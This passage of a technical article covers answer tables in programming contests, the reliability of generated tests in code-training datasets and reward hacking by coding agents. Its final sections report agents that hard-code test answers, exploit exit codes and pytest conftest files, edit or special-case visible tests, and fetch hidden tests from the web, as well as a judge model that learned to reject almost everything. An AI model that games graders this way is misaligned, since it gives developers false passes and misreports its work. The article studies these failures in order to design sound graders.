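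A file of 65,536 bytes contains 524,288 bits, so there are at most about 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ different programs of that length. If someone draws n tests at random, the union bound applies as it did to the 50 prepared submissions. The chance that any program with an error rate of 1% or more passes them all is at most 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ × 0.99ⁿ. To get this below 5%, it is enough to have

n ≥ 100 × (524,288 ln 2 + ln 20) ≈ 36.3 million

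or about 36 million tests. If the author had finished the program before anyone drew the tests, 299 would have been enough. The larger number covers every possible program at once, so it holds even if the author studied all the tests and chose the program that fitted them best.

If the maximum program length is agreed in advance, a lower limit requires fewer tests. A limit of 647 bytes, the length of eve__fuyuki's factorial program, requires about 359,000 tests. A limit of 130 bytes, the length of the general solution to the toy prime problem, requires about 72,000. A thousand tests would be enough only for a limit of one byte.

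The bound again covers the worst case, but the number is large partly because of a real danger. A 64 KB program can store the answers to up to about 430,000 yes-or-no tests. It needn't store the inputs, because compact lookup methods can return the right bit for each listed input using little more than one bit per test. Such a program could pass 400,000 visible tests and be wrong on half of all other inputs. With fewer tests than that, a 64 KB limit can't by itself rule out that the author stored the answers.

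Counting only the code specific to the program gives a better guarantee. All 19,385 bytes of hari64's program would require almost 11 million tests. If everyone could use hari64's library code without counting its length, only about 11,000 bytes would count, and about 6 million tests would be enough. The library has to exist before anyone draws the tests, because otherwise the author could hide the answers in it.

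## When is it fair to submit only the answers?

In an output-only task, the organisers give contestants the inputs and ask only for the outputs, so limits on source length don't matter. Under IOI's *Competition rules (Draft 1.0)* (2010), contestants may write programs to help them find the outputs, but the judge doesn't grade those programs. The Indonesian national olympiad's rules, in TOKI's *Olimpiade Sains Nasional 2025 Bidang Informatika* (2025), also allow contestants to work out the answers by hand.

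In an output-only task, the output files are a complete answer table. The table in the toy prime problem was correct because it covered all ten inputs that the statement allowed. In an output-only task, the organisers hand out every allowed input, so a set of files with the right output for each one is also correct.

### The first output-only tasks

*20 Years of IOI Competition Tasks* (Verhoeff, 2009) names Double Crypt, which Verhoeff wrote for the 2001 contest, as the IOI's first output-only task. Contestants received ten messages, each in its original form and encrypted twice with different keys, and had to find both keys. To make this possible, the setters fixed most of each key at zero. In the hardest cases, each key had five unknown hexadecimal digits, or about a million possibilities (2²⁰).

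Trying every pair of keys could take 2⁴⁰ attempts, or about 1.1 trillion. *IOI'01 Competition* (Nummenmaa, Mäkinen and Aho, 2001) reports that the contest computers managed about half a million encryptions a second, so the search could last 25 days. The intended method encrypts the original message with every possible first key and stores the results. It then decrypts the final message with every possible second key until a result matches a stored one, which reveals both keys. Even though decryption took twice as long as encryption, the whole search needed only about six seconds.

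Contestants could solve eight of the ten cases without this idea. One was the example from the task statement, which came with its answer. Another was small enough to solve by hand with a tool the organisers supplied, and a search through all pairs of keys quickly solved two more. Three larger cases shared the same original message, so one search could solve them together in at most about 2.4 hours. The eighth looked hard, but comparing the input files would show that it had the same answer as one of the easy cases.

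None of this was cheating, because the task required only working keys. Still, Nummenmaa and colleagues note that contestants could not score more than a few points without a program.

XOR followed in 2002. Contestants received ten black-and-white images and had to draw each one, starting from a white screen, with as few operations as possible. Each operation inverted all the pixels in a rectangle. The organisers knew an efficient method that never needed more than twice the minimum number of operations, but not one that always found the minimum, so they scored contestants relative to each other.

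Verhoeff explains that the IOI introduced output-only tasks to make certain hard problems acceptable. On these problems, secret tests may miss the cases where a program fails or does exceptionally well. In an output-only task, contestants have the inputs, so they know exactly which cases count.

Verhoeff's table of the 101 IOI tasks up to 2008 marks six as output-only, one of which was also interactive. In a task called Reverse, the output was a small program. The six tasks were difficult, and on five of them fewer than 10% of contestants scored 90 points or more.

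### Programs and output files in one task

Until 2024, each IOI task was either a programming task or an output-only task. The contest rules of the IOI (2025) apply this distinction to subtasks instead, so one task can contain both kinds, and the 2026 rules kept the change. A Codeforces user, hieudxm, compared the old and new wording and asked who had proposed the new format and why. Nobody who replied knew the reason, though some had already seen a mixed task in the practice contest.

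A submission to a mixed task can contain one C++ source file and one output file for each output-only subtask. The grading instructions of the IOI (2025) set the order in which the judge uses them:

1. If the submission has an output file for the subtask, the judge grades that file.
2. If there is no such file but there is a program, the judge runs the program and grades its output.

A contestant can write one program for most of the subtasks and add a file for the one where it does badly. The file takes priority even if it's worse than the program's output. A worse file does little harm, because the contestant keeps their best score for each subtask and can resubmit the program without the file.

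An output file can contain answers that a program couldn't produce under contest conditions. The judge limits a program's time and memory, but a contestant can run a search on their own workstation for hours and submit only the results. The file can also be much longer than source code is allowed to be. An answer with 200,000 six-digit numbers takes up 1.4 MB, about 27 times the IOI's source-length limit of 50 KiB.

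### Triple Peaks

Triple Peaks, by Kamil Dębowski, was one of the tasks on the first day of the 2025 contest. It describes a mountain range as a list of N peaks, each with a whole-number height from 1 to N − 1. Three peaks form a "mythical" triple if their heights are the same three numbers as the distances between them, in any order. In the range

4, 1, 4, 3, 2, 6, 1

the second, fourth and fifth peaks have heights 1, 3 and 2. The distances between them are 2, 3 and 1, so they form a mythical triple. The range contains three such triples.

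Part I of IOI's *Triple Peaks* was an ordinary programming problem worth 70 points. Contestants had to write a program that counts the mythical triples in any range of up to 200,000 peaks, and the judge ran it on secret tests. Part II, worth 30 points, reversed the problem. Contestants had to construct ranges with many mythical triples. For each of six subtasks, the statement gave the largest number of peaks allowed, M, and the number of triples needed for full marks, K. A valid range with T triples earned

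5 × min(1, T / K)

points. An invalid range earned nothing.

A simple construction earns a few points. If the heights repeat the pattern 1, 1, 2, any three neighbouring peaks have heights 1, 1 and 2 in some order. The distances between them are also 1, 1 and 2, so they form a mythical triple. No other three peaks do, because the outer two would be more than 2 apart and no height is greater than 2. The range therefore has N − 2 triples.

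| Subtask | Peaks allowed (M) | Triples for full marks (K) | Points for the pattern 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 30 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 500 | 2,000 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 700,000 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 200,000 | 12,000,000 | 0.08 |

The pattern earns about 5.3 of the 30 points, more than half of them on the smallest subtask. It has almost one triple per peak at every size, while full marks require 1.5 triples per peak in subtask 7 and 60 in subtask 12. Contestants needed a better construction for the large ranges, but one that works well for 200,000 peaks can still produce too few triples for full marks with 20. A contestant with 26 triples in subtask 7 would get 4.33 points and could then improve those 20 heights by hand or with a separate search.

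A contestant who had solved Part I could also use their program to count the triples in a Part II construction before submitting it.

Even strong contestants scored very differently on Triple Peaks. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 100 points for the overall winner and 44.83 for the contestant ranked 29th. Part I awarded only whole points, so the 0.83 must come from a construction that fell short of its target. That contestant had 436.72 points in total, and the gold medal threshold was 438.30, according to the IOI's contest statistics (2025). The gap of 1.58 points was less than a third of what one construction was worth. These two scores don't show how the other 328 contestants did.

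Practice sites had to adapt to the new format. On the Chinese site Luogu, *P13536 Triple Peaks* (2025) covers only the counting part, and a separate problem covers the constructions.

### Other contests that collect answers

The Kattis format has a problem type called submit-answer, in which contestants send answers to the test cases instead of source code. This rules out static validators. Setters also can't combine the type with interactive or multi-pass problems, because both need a program to run. In a multi-pass problem, the judge runs the program several times and the checker creates each new input.

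Setters can still award partial credit. A Kattis checker can multiply the points for a test by any number from 0 to 1, so it could score the constructions in Triple Peaks by using T / K, or 1 if the range reached the target.

In Meta's Hacker Cup, contestants download a large input, run their own program on their own computer and have six minutes to return the output. -is-this-fft-, who wrote a guide to this format on Codeforces, mentions an input from the previous year's first round with 6 million lines. Nobody could answer that by hand, so contestants need a program that works on inputs they haven't studied. This makes the format more like secret tests than like Double Crypt.

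The result also depends on the contestant's computer and how they use it. When -is-this-fft- pasted the 6 million lines into a code editor's terminal, the editor froze. One commenter reported missing the next round because their program, which used some code copied from the guide, ran for more than six minutes. With their usual template, it took less than a minute.

Another commenter wrote that someone could win the Hacker Cup by running a parallel program on a supercomputer cluster. When others asked whether anyone had gained a real advantage this way, a user pointed to a problem on which many contestants had used several processor cores or come close to the six-minute limit. But better hardware rarely makes up for a bad algorithm. One program in the discussion needed a number of steps proportional to N², with N up to 4 million, and -is-this-fft- estimated that it would take a day or two.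 It would have needed a computer 240 to 480 times as fast to finish in six minutes.

Teams in the first round of the ICPC in Japan don't face this problem because they upload their source files and the organisers' system runs them. The 2025 guide, *How to use DOMjudge contest system*, describes this process but doesn't mention an earlier format or explain why the organisers chose this one.

### What makes an answer table legitimate

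An answer table is a fair solution if the given inputs are the whole task, the checker tests each answer against the problem statement, guessing is unlikely to succeed and the organisers control copying. Under the first condition, a table that answers every input solves the whole task. The checker ensures that the answers are right, and the last two conditions make it likely that the contestant found them by working on the problem.

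The constructions in Triple Peaks meet the condition on inputs, because the statement lists all six pairs of M and K. Contestants could even submit a program that checked whether M was 20 and returned a stored list. In Part I, code that recognised a particular secret test would be grounds for suspicion. The IOI's rule against reverse engineering is irrelevant in Part II, because the organisers have already given contestants the data.

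Part I would break this condition if the IOI published its test inputs and collected only the counts. A simple method goes through every pair of peaks and works out the few places where a third could complete a triple. A range of 200,000 peaks has about 20 billion pairs. At 10 nanoseconds per pair, the program would need a little over three minutes, which is far too long for a judge but not for a contestant with five hours. Thirty such ranges would take 100 minutes. The counts would all be correct, but the contestant wouldn't have written a fast program that works on any valid range, as the task requires.

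The checker has to test whether an answer meets the problem's requirements, not whether it matches a stored file. For Double Crypt, it can encrypt the original message with the two submitted keys and compare the result with the final message. For XOR, it can carry out the submitted operations and check that they produce the required image. Comparing the operations with the organisers' own list would have been wrong, because an image can have several equally good solutions and a contestant might find a better one than the organisers did.

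A checker that omits a condition is just as harmful. If the checker for Triple Peaks didn't enforce the limit of 20 peaks, a contestant could repeat the pattern 1, 1, 2 until the range had 32 peaks. That range would contain 30 triples, enough for full marks on subtask 7.

In the hard cases of Double Crypt, a random pair of keys had about one chance in 1.1 trillion of being right, so guessing was hopeless. Guessing is much easier when the answers are small numbers. Singapore Informatics League's *Task Editorial* (2025) lists 15, 3 and 5 as the answers to one task's three subtasks. If teams could submit any number of times without a penalty, a team that tried 1, 2, 3 and so on would have all three after 15 attempts.

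Yes-or-no answers are too easy to guess in an output-only problem. In TOKI's contest, contestants can normally make 50 submissions per problem, and in output-only problems they keep their best score for each test. Someone could get full marks with two submissions, one answering "yes" for every test and the other answering "no". Setters can prevent this by asking for something harder to guess. In Forišek's map-colouring example, they could ask for the colouring itself instead of the number of colours. A contestant might guess that three colours are enough, but would still have to find a valid colouring.

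Copying is harder to detect in output files than in programs. Each case of Double Crypt had only one correct pair of keys, so a copied answer was identical to an honest one. Two contestants who worked separately on Triple Peaks would probably submit different large ranges, so identical files would be suspicious. But a copier could reverse the list of heights, and the number of triples would stay the same because the peaks keep their heights and the distances between them.

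Organisers therefore have to prevent contestants from sharing answers. At the IOI, everyone competes at the same time under quarantine. TOKI's open online contest, which uses the same problems as the Indonesian olympiad, lets people choose their own five-hour window within a longer period. Someone who finishes early could send the output files to a friend who hasn't started. If the contest awarded medals based on those files, a correct file would be poor evidence that the contestant had solved the task.

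With relative scoring, copying or leaks can also lower other people's scores. In a task where teams placed walls on a grid to make a robot visit as many cells as possible, Singapore Informatics League's *Post-Contest Report* (2025) gives the score for each subtask as

15 × (x / y)²

where x is the number of cells in the team's best construction and y is the highest number that any team reached. If the best honest construction visits 100 cells, it earns 15 points. If another team then submits a leaked construction with 120, the honest team drops to 10.4. In Triple Peaks, the targets were fixed, so one contestant's answer couldn't change another's score.

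### What output files can't show

An output file shows that a contestant found a good answer to a particular input, but not how. Verhoeff points out that contestants may write a separate program for each input, or one program to classify the inputs and others to solve each kind. Both are reasonable ways to work on a hard problem, and part of the skill is noticing what makes an input special, as with the repeated answer in Double Crypt. But ten good answers may not come from a method that would solve other inputs.

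Verhoeff sees advantages and a drawback for the organisers. They don't have to compile or run anything, and the choice of programming language doesn't matter. But they don't collect the programs, so they have no record of the algorithms that contestants developed. In Double Crypt, for example, the file with the correct answer to one of the three medium-sized cases would be identical whether the contestant found it by clever searching in less than half a second or by trying every pair of keys for more than an hour.

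The mixed format can preserve some of this information. A contestant in Triple Peaks could submit a program that constructed the ranges, and the organisers could read it to see how it worked. Its score would still depend only on the six given pairs of M and K, and the program might contain nothing but stored lists. The organisers could run it with M = 1,000 to find out whether the method worked for other sizes, which they couldn't do with an output file.

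## How good are the tests that training graders use?

Developers who train language models on contest problems need the tests as well as the problem statements. Statements are easy to find. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than 100,000 programming problems have a public statement and a public correct solution, but most of the tests aren't public. Codeforces publishes only part of each long test, and LeetCode, a site where people practise for job interviews, doesn't release its hidden tests, according to *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026).

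Developers can't send a model's programs to Codeforces for grading because the site prohibits automated submissions and limits how often anyone can submit, according to *InteractBench* (2026). Reinforcement learning can require hundreds of verdicts on a single problem. Some developers license problems from coding platforms; the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on these and on problems from open collections. Most public training sets contain substitute tests, which their builders produced using a program or a language model.

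### Two error rates

A test set's false-accept rate is the share of incorrect programs that pass every test, and its false-reject rate is the share of correct programs that fail at least one. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a grader that rejected every program would have a false-accept rate of zero.

On hard problems, even a low false-accept rate can lead a grader to reward more wrong programs than correct ones, because most attempts are wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones, and a model makes 100 attempts. If 50 attempts are correct, the grader rewards on average 45 correct programs and 5 wrong ones. If only 5 are correct, it rewards on average 4.5 correct programs and 9.5 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rewards go to wrong programs.

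### Guessing how programs will fail

DeepMind's CodeContests, a widely used training set from 2022, got most of its tests by mutation, which means making random changes to existing inputs. The builders of another set, TACO, asked a language model to write inputs directly, which works only for small ones. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, instead had a model, GPT-4o, write programs that generate inputs. Their dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems and uses four kinds of input:

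- small inputs that the model writes itself, in the style of the sample tests;
- random inputs from a generator that covers the full range the statement allows;
- for problems with only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, random inputs for each answer (these replace the previous kind);
- "hacking" inputs, for which the model describes some slow or careless solutions, works out where they would fail and writes a generator for each case.

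One of their examples shows why the last kind is needed. A program is given a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights and must find the longest walk to the right that never goes up. A model's solution tried every starting square and walked until it had to stop. If the heights are random, a walk ends after fewer than two comparisons on average, so the solution makes under 200,000 comparisons and passes. If the heights fall steadily from left to right, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the solution needs about 5 billion comparisons and runs out of time. One of the hacking generators produced such a row.

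The expected outputs come from up to eight human solutions per problem. The builders kept a problem only if two of its solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. They started with 32,500 problems and lost almost a fifth. For 6.6% of the problems, every supposedly correct solution was wrong.

He and colleagues compared the tests' verdicts with official ones on 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They had to submit programs to Codeforces by hand. For AtCoder, they used a partial archive of official tests that the site once published. When a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote programs for the hardest problems, 17.8% of those that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 55.9% of those that passed HardTests. On the easiest problems, the figure was about 95% for both. HardTests also accepted more of the correct programs, 91.7% on average compared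 with 79.0% for TACO.

The advantage is smaller for programs by people. Of the human programs that passed HardTests, 79.1% were correct, slightly below TACO's 81.5%, but HardTests rejected far fewer correct programs. He and colleagues suggest that weaker programmers more often write code that works but is too slow, which large tests catch well. Among the incorrect programs, 30.0% of those by language models were too slow, compared with 14.9% of those by people.

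### Keeping invalid inputs out

If a test breaks the limits in the problem statement, a correct program may crash on it or print something different from the stored answer. Under an all-or-nothing reward, one such test can make a problem unsolvable.

Wang and colleagues used a second model to check the test inputs. One agent writes the generator and about 20 commands for running it, and the other writes an input validator. If an input breaks a rule, the validator reports which one, and the first agent corrects its generator. The validator has to accept the sample tests, which catches validators that are too strict. Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to find validators that omit a rule.

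They then ran their validators on the tests that CodeContests had generated and found that 0.79 million of the 1.18 million (67.1%) were valid. To measure how invalid tests affected verdicts, they ran 1.72 million human submissions on the old and new tests. The submissions covered 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs for each. On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The smallest version of the new set has only 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as CodeContests, but it correctly judged at least 90% of the correct programs and at least 90% of the incorrect ones on over 80% more problems.

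Missing checkers also caused false rejections. CodeContests compares each output with one stored answer, even if a problem has several correct answers. TACO does the same, and its tests rejected a division program because it printed more decimal places than the stored answer. Time limits can also cause false rejections if problem setters chose them for a fast language like C++. The Beam model's developers therefore generated Python solutions to check for this, and didn't use a problem for Python if its solution took unusually long.

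*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests validators more thoroughly. A model writes three validators, 10 valid inputs and 30 that are only just invalid, and the system keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. It chooses checkers the same way. For interactive problems, the model puts small mistakes into copies of a correct solution, such as "less than" in place of "at most". The system then looks for a judging program that accepts the original and rejects as many altered copies as possible.

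AutoCode uses three kinds of generator, which produce every possible small input, random and extreme inputs, and inputs designed to slow programs down. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, each with 33 programs written by language models, its verdicts matched the official ones 98.7% of the time. It accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. Leaving out any one kind of generator raised the share of wrong programs it accepted to only 1.4% to 1.7%, so the three kinds seem to catch many of the same mistakes.

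VeriContest proves that its test inputs are valid. For each of 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, Xie and colleagues provide a precise logical specification, a program that the original judge accepted, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, checks the proof. A model writes the input generators, and Verus must confirm that every input they produce obeys the specified limits. The verified program then supplies the answers. A test can be invalid or have an incorrect stored answer only if the specification is wrong.

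Xie and colleagues looked for errors in the specifications by making about 2,250 negative tests per problem, each pairing a valid input with a wrong output. Some of the wrong outputs came from deliberately damaged copies of the verified program. The tests exposed 60 incomplete specifications. In one problem, the program had to return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 twice if the number wasn't there, but the specification accepted −9 and −8.

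The proofs don't show that the tests are hard. The tests exercise 99.6% of the lines in the verified programs, but another program may contain a mistake in code that has no counterpart in the verified one. Xie and colleagues don't report how many wrong programs pass the tests. They also had to leave out contest problems that need decimal numbers or certain data structures.

### Models that hack individual programs

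The hacking inputs in HardTests target hypothetical mistakes that a model generates. The system in *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead reads a particular program and tries to break it, much as a Codeforces contestant would. It can run the program on small inputs to test for a possible flaw, and use Python to calculate, for instance, how many steps the worst case would take. It then writes a generator for the full-sized test. If the attempt fails, the system gets feedback and can try again, up to five times.

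The targets were programs that had passed the CodeContests+ tests but had been rejected by the official judge. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of them and GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%. DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.8% when it had to answer without reasoning first. About 0.4% of the programs compared hash values of texts, as in Forišek's example, and CodeHacker broke all of these. Among about 75,000 random texts, there is an even chance that two have the same 32-bit hash.

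CodeHacker judges a hack much as Codeforces does. It takes the right answer from a trusted solution, never from the model that wrote the test, and it doesn't count invalid inputs.

CodeHacker differs from Codeforces mainly in its validator. Codeforces uses one written by the problem setters, while CodeHacker starts with one written by a model and tests it before hacking anything else. It tries illegal inputs that the validator might accept and unusual legal ones that it might reject. In CodeContests+, this exposed both kinds of fault. One validator rejected memory blocks of size 1, which the problem statement allowed. Another accepted about 2 million friendships in a problem with a limit of 100,000, so a correct program could have run out of time. People still had to repair the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for hard problems. Experts inspected 600 of the finished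 hacks and found them all valid.

We can't compare these success rates directly with those of human hackers. About half of the hacks that Codeforces runs succeed, but contestants choose their own targets and don't know in advance whether a program is wrong. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Beyond the Verdict*. In October 2026 they tested models on 1,046 programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese site. All had passed the standard tests before a user hacked them. The strongest model broke 77.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1%, with one attempt per program and without running any code. People had broken every program in the set, but they could take as long as they liked, and the set leaves out faults that nobody found.

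Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Arbiter, to judge programs and find counterexamples. At first they rewarded it only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by rejecting nearly everything, and it almost stopped running tests. They then gave most of the reward for finding an input that made the program fail. Across all their benchmarks, the share of wrong programs for which it found such an input rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

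This reward still treats the two verdicts differently. A valid counterexample proves that a program is wrong, even if the program passed the official tests. Deng and colleagues show two cases where Arbiter found a counterexample to a program that had passed them. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a program is correct, so the model can still earn the full reward for a correct program by guessing.

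Dataset builders can add successful hacks to the permanent tests, as Codeforces does. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes this for SWE-Gym, a training set of repairs to real software. The builders turned counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. They labelled some repairs as wrongly accepted, and kept a new test only if all the other repairs, including the reference repair, passed it. Two people then checked 15 of the labelled repairs. One agreed with the label in 10 cases and the other in 12, so some labels may have been mistaken.

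### Two comparisons that disagree

Zhou and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both measured the earlier test sets on human submissions and got very different results. Zhou and colleagues used 7,538 problems and almost 196,000 submissions, half of them correct. In the table, the figures from Shi and colleagues cover 1,000 problems that each have only one correct output. CodeContests++ is their name for CodeContests+ with the repaired validators and checkers and the new hacks.

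| Test set | Wrong accepted (Zhou and colleagues) | Correct rejected (Zhou and colleagues) | Wrong accepted (Shi and colleagues) | Correct rejected (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
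| CodeContests++ | Not tested | Not tested | 3.7% | 4.1% |

CodeContests has the lowest false-accept rate of the four older sets in the first comparison but the highest in the second. Shi and colleagues removed all invalid inputs before making the second comparison. Those inputs had caused both correct and incorrect programs to fail, so the tests looked stricter than they were.

Invalid inputs are a less convincing explanation for CodeContests+, since Shi and colleagues found 99.66% of its inputs valid. Differences in checkers, time limits and compilers probably matter too. Shi and colleagues ran only C++ programs and used the same compiler settings as Codeforces. A published error rate therefore depends on the whole grader, and a developer who runs the same tests on a slower machine may get a different rate.

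The 3.7% for CodeContests++ may also be too favourable. The system wrote its hacks against wrong programs that had passed CodeContests+, and those programs were probably also used to measure the improvement. New programs with other mistakes might pass more often.

Stronger tests can also reject more correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) gives examples from individual problems. On one, generated tests cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 20.3% to 3.0%, but the share of supposedly correct programs accepted also fell, from 100% to 80.5%. On another, that second share fell by 7.3 points, but the rejected programs turned out to have bugs. On a third, the new inputs were so demanding that most correct programs ran out of time. Someone had to read the programs to tell these cases apart, because the acceptance rates alone were not enough.

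### What better tests change in training

He and colleagues first tried rejection sampling, in which a model writes several solutions and developers train it on those that pass the tests. They tested this on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. After Qwen3-4B was trained on about 5,000 of its own passing solutions, the share of problems it solved fell from 38.5% to 36.0% at the first attempt but rose from 56.2% to 60.0% within ten attempts. Training on failing solutions lowered both figures. Passing solutions were therefore better training material than failing ones, but the experiment didn't compare HardTests with a weaker test set.

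In a reinforcement learning experiment, the same model was trained twice on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. The version trained with HardTests solved 39.4% of 105 evaluation problems on the first attempt, compared with 37.0% for the other version. Within ten attempts, it solved 64.8%, compared with 57.1%, a difference of about eight problems.

In a similar experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found smaller gains. Training with CodeContests+ instead of CodeContests raised the success rate from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

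In both studies, the weaker tests also rejected many more correct programs, so the gains may come from rewarding correct programs more reliably and not from catching wrong ones. The CodeHacker study separates these explanations better because its hacks changed the false-accept rate much more than the false-reject rate. Its percentages imply that the untrained Qwen3-4B solved 122 of 287 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 126 after training with CodeContests+ and 134 after training with CodeContests++. The eight-problem difference favours the stronger tests, but each problem was attempted only once, so much depends on luck. LiveCodeBench also has errors. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) lists nine of its problems where the checker rejects a valid solution or the reference data contradict themselves.

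Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, designed an experiment to measure the harm from wrongly accepted programs. The tasks were 250 short Python exercises with about three tests each. Zhang trained one copy of a small model with these tests and another with a separate set of about 105 tests per task, and repeated this with five random seeds. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new exercises, the copy trained with the stronger tests was only 0.2 points better, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely according to the statistical analysis.

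The share of rewards that went to wrong programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. This is good evidence that a few weak tests needn't ruin a training run, at least for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. A stronger model trained for longer might learn to exploit weak tests. Rewards for wrong programs also don't cancel out like random errors in the verdict, because the same wrong program passes every time.

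Developers can find the weak tasks before training. Zhang took 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The tasks with high counts were mostly the ones that later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Slow programs, wrong programs and tables

Many of the wrongly accepted programs in these studies were slow. According to He and colleagues, nearly half of the programs that pass CodeContests' own tests give the right answers but take too long on human-written tests. Catching them requires a realistic time limit and a large input with the right structure, like the falling row of heights, rather than more small tests.

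Other programs contain ordinary bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the first of three models that had been rewarded but failed a larger test set, and judged that 47.6% were really wrong. The rest failed because of faults in the tests. The largest group of genuine errors contained 55 different programs, and none showed signs of an attempt to exploit the grader. To catch bugs like these, developers need complete sets of small inputs, special cases and hacks aimed at individual programs.

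Sometimes the fault is in the grader rather than the test inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a deliberately simple grader accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. When the grader was changed to check the value each program returned and ignore what the program printed, it accepted 26, and hidden tests caught those.

None of these studies reports a wrong program that passed by storing answers. They were unlikely to find one, because most of the programs came from people and models that had never seen the substitute tests. An answer table that covers every allowed input is a correct solution and needs no remedy. To catch code written for specific tests, a developer can generate new inputs by changing the random seed in the CodeContests+ generators.

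## Which contest rules work for a model in training?

Models do store answers when they can see the tests. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands, often work in the same directory as the tests used to grade their code. Contest organisers have long had rules against storing answers, but they designed those rules for people who write only a few dozen programs. A model in training may attempt the same problem many times, and each reward changes the model.

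### Secret tests without a submission limit

A training grader can keep its tests as secret as the IOI does, but it doesn't stop accepting submissions after 50. It rewards the model based on the same tests each time the training run returns to a problem. The reward is then a covert channel that leaks information about the tests, as a contest verdict does, except that the information ends up in the model's parameters.

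Rewards can reveal quite little about the hidden tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training on 1,461 contest problems, with at most 10 tests each, for 500 steps with a batch size of 64. If the batch size counts single attempts, that makes 32,000 attempts, or about 22 per problem. An all-or-nothing reward carries at most one bit, so the model can learn at most about 22 bits about each problem's tests. That could cover the answers to ten yes-or-no tests, but not one thirty-bit number. If developers reward the share of tests passed instead, ten tests allow 11 different rewards, and the limit rises to about 76 bits. The model also gets credit for each correct stored answer separately, so it doesn't have to guess all ten at once.

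A trick that works on every problem is far easier to learn, because all 32,000 rewards can reinforce it. In the same study, a manual check of 400 submissions that software had labelled as cheating confirmed all 400. Half relied on exit codes and half on a file called conftest, which can change how the Python testing tool pytest runs. Neither trick requires knowing the test inputs, so keeping the inputs secret isn't enough to prevent them.

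### Tests in the working directory

Contest judges run each program in a directory without test data. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied what happens without this rule. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and ten minutes for each. The directory contained the problem statement, a solution template, a file of tests and a script that ran them, and the agent could read and edit everything. Gabor and colleagues had removed a random 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

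Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which accepted only one of several correct outputs or broke the limits in the problem statement. The table counts programs, out of a total of one per agent for each problem.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers, 145 sound problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heuristic that doesn't solve the problem in general, 145 sound problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
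| Stored answers, 9 faulty problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The agents stored answers in about 1% of their attempts at sound problems and a third of their attempts at faulty ones. They could hardly have passed some of the faulty problems any other way. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no clear overall trend over time.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately gave every problem faulty tests. They either changed one expected answer, for instance from 2 to 3, or added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the problem statement, so any program that passed must have broken the instructions. With one expected answer changed, GPT-5 passed the tests for 2.9% of 103 contest problems but 76% of 349 repairs to real software.

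Zhong and colleagues tested the contest rule of hiding the tests on the software tasks. Cheating fell to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped the models from editing the tests, but not from writing special cases for them. Contests compromise by showing a few sample tests and keeping a larger set secret, which might also work for models.

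Some developers already use the rule in training. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a grader that adds its tests to the environment only after the agent has finished. The developers also ran all 14,601 task environments before training and found 6.9% invalid, mostly because they failed checks on their own starting state.

An agent given a clean directory can still find hidden tests if it can search elsewhere. The coding-tool company Cursor reports that one agent found a web page with a benchmark's hidden tests and the correct repair. Another obtained hidden test files and copied the expected error message into its code. Contest judges prevent this by blocking access to the network and the rest of the disk, but many agents need both.

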